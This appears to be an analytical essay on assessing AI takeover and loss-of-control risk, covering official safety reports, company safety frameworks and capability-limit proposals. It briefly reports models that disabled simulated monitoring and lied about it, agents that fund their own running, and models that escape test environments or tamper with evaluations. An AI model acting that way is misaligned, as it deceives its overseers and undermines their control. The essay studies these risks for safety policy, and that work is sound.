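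Thorstad examined several reasons to expect existential risk to fall, including that humanity will grow wiser, that richer societies will spend more on safety, and that people will settle other planets. He thinks these reasons are too weak to show that the risk will fall both soon and by a very large amount. His objection to the argument about settling other planets is particularly relevant to takeover, because an AI could travel to Mars at least as easily as people could.

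But AI might also end the danger, as earlier technologies could not. Once people had very capable AIs they could trust, those AIs could help stop later ones from taking over. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* describes a plan of this kind sketched by Barak. People would use monitoring and control to keep aligned AIs ahead of misaligned ones, so that the misaligned ones never became capable enough to endanger the world. Barak thinks humanity will quickly lose control on its current path. His plan would also need a limit on the pace of progress, and he does not know a good way to set one.

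The plan gives a concrete reason to expect the risk to decline, as Thorstad asks, but it works only if somebody maintains the lead. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AIs have enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control if something sets it off. They think it very likely that something eventually will, because ordinary malfunctions could happen even if developers solved alignment. Preparedness then means using emergency plans, tests and monitoring to hold the danger in "perennial suspension".

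This is a good argument against expecting the risk of serious accidents to reach zero. It is weaker for takeover, because a malfunctioning AI that does not want control is much less likely to end up with it than one that plots for years. Reliable alignment would therefore greatly lower the risk of takeover, as long as every later developer also used it. In the seven-year example, we could not tell from seven years of experience whether the risk would stay at 1 percent or keep halving.

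### Official assessments

Official assessments of loss of control mostly describe the present. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This is close to takeover, although an AI could escape control without running the world.

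They list seven abilities that could matter:

- acting autonomously on long-term plans;
- deceiving people;
- inferring what people believe and want;
- recognising its own situation, such as being under test;
- evading oversight;
- persuading people;
- copying itself and adapting to new conditions.

Researchers found only early signs of the abilities needed for a loss of control, too weak to enable one. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated monitoring and then lied about it. But agents consistently failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and could not pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. To cause a loss of control, an AI would also have to combine many abilities over a long time in the real world.

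Some of this evidence quickly became outdated. The self-copying tests used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. According to the report, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, while today's agents can carry out projects that take days. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack does not show that they could have taken over, but anyone who repeats the February finding in December needs newer evidence.

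Bengio and colleagues account for some of the changes in the threshold. They say a loss of control requires an AI with the capability and inclination to cause it, and a suitable environment. The environment includes how critical the systems the AI works with are, what it can reach and what it has permission to do, so an unchanged model becomes more dangerous when somebody connects it to a power grid. But they do not estimate how hard the rest of the world would be to overcome, or how that will change. They accept that it is difficult to say at what level a model would need mandatory safeguards, and that abilities may combine in ways nobody yet understands.

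The Singapore Consensus, an international agreement on research priorities published in July, contains the same conclusion. Bengio and colleagues write that evidence of abilities that could undermine control is growing, but that current abilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control". They cite the February report for this, so it is not a separate finding. At the seven-month doubling time in the February report, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown about fivefold between the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and July 2026.

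The Singapore document covers change elsewhere more fully. It describes projects in which agents already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and scientists' fears that some AIs may soon spread through computer networks like invasive species. It also makes societal resilience one of its four main research areas, because its contributors had seen prevention failing in some cases. Resilience is the part of the threshold that developers cannot change by altering their models, so including it is a step towards assessing both AI systems and society's ability to withstand them.

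### Thresholds in company policies

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the February report. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In the October 2024 version, this meant roughly two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in a single year. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra, after reading METR's study, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. METR compared progress with the pace since March 2024, however, so its "twice as fast" is not exactly the same as the policy's.

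A threshold of this kind compares AI with its own past. It is useful as a warning that assessments will soon be out of date, but it doesn't depend on whether defenders have also become twice as fast.

Some companies' safety policies also depend on what other developers do. In its framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still protect its own model better than the rival did. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, on the grounds that its own addition to the risk would then be small. Meta's framework of February 2025 reserved its highest risk category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic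 plan, so a model could leave the category when others offered the same help.

These clauses make some sense for misuse, because a terrorist who already has one model gains little from a second that is no better. They make much less sense for takeover. If one misaligned model has a 5 percent chance of taking over, a second with an independent 5 percent chance raises the total to 9.75 percent, nearly double. The two might also cooperate. The added risk would be small only if the models would get in each other's way, or if the first had already made the world much better defended. A rival's release is not evidence of either, so it is a poor reason to relax safeguards against takeover.

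### Limits relative to people

In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and "as human capabilities grow". Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, beginning with better ways to monitor what their AIs do. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

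NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman also said monitoring and alignment will constrain progress first, but that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

The proposal rightly makes the danger depend on a comparison with people, but "people" could mean two different things. If it means people without AI, human capabilities will barely change and the limit will be almost fixed. If it means people with their AI tools, the limit will rise whenever the tools improve, even if people can no longer do without them. Neither limit would depend on whether the world had repaired its software, which a takeover threshold has to take into account.

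The suggested yardstick, perplexity, measures only the AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it has not seen. Developers usually use its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss is better. Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then to 47 percent. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50 percent.

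Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He worries that AI could produce an avalanche of improvements in training as soon as 2027. The proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

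He accepts that the measure has several weaknesses. Companies test on different data, and OpenAI's figures come from predicting its own internal code. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger gains in ability. Nobody can tell from the score whether a model has a particular ability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that no one predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the chart.

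Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the gains from reinforcement learning afterwards.

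OpenAI's older models show how much this can matter. The table gives figures from Kaplan's reply, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The index is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
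| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. If the rewards in that training are flawed, agents may learn to chase scores or acquire unintended goals.

He would combine several approaches: benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors who work inside the companies. He would also have developers wait a while before using a new model internally to build its successor. Most of these proposals measure the AI or slow its development.

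Kaplan also suggests strengthening the defenders by improving the AIs that monitor models as the models grow more capable. He thinks the monitors could then keep catching specific misbehaviour, such as escaping from a test environment or tampering with an evaluation. In the opening example, this would mean raising the threshold for one route as fast as the AI improves. But stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, as he acknowledges, so the monitors may have less to examine when they need more.

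### When to redo an assessment

The Sienickis conclude that people must reassess control whenever an AI system or its conditions of use change. For a takeover assessment, this would include at least these events:

- Developers improve the model, give it new tools or run many more copies of it. As o3 shows, large gains need not involve a new round of pretraining.
- Somebody gives an unchanged model wider permissions or more important work.
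- A comparable model spreads, which may bring the AI new allies or new opponents.
- Defences change, for example when engineers repair widely used software or an army automates its weapons.
- Researchers discover that a model recognised its tests, so its earlier good behaviour may prove little.

An assessment should also have an expiry date, because many small changes can add up even if none of them seems worth a new test. Suppose assessors find that an AI has a quarter of the capability it needs for takeover, and they expect that threshold to double every year. If the AI's capability doubles every six months, it will reach the threshold in two years. If its growth speeds up to a doubling every three months, it will take eight months. Assessors who are unsure of the pace should use the shorter time and repeat the assessment well before it runs out.

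The Sienickis use the term "control lag" for cases in which an AI system changes faster than people can assess the changes and respond. If a company updates its agents every two months but needs four months to test them and adjust its safeguards, it is always relying on test results for an older version. It can avoid this by not using a new version until testing is complete, or by setting limits strict enough to cover the next few versions.

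Changes outside the company are harder to track. A developer knows when it has retrained a model, but may not know that a hospital using the model has dismissed the last staff who could work without it. The hospital has no reason to tell the developer, and no single agency collects such information from hospitals, banks, power companies and armies.
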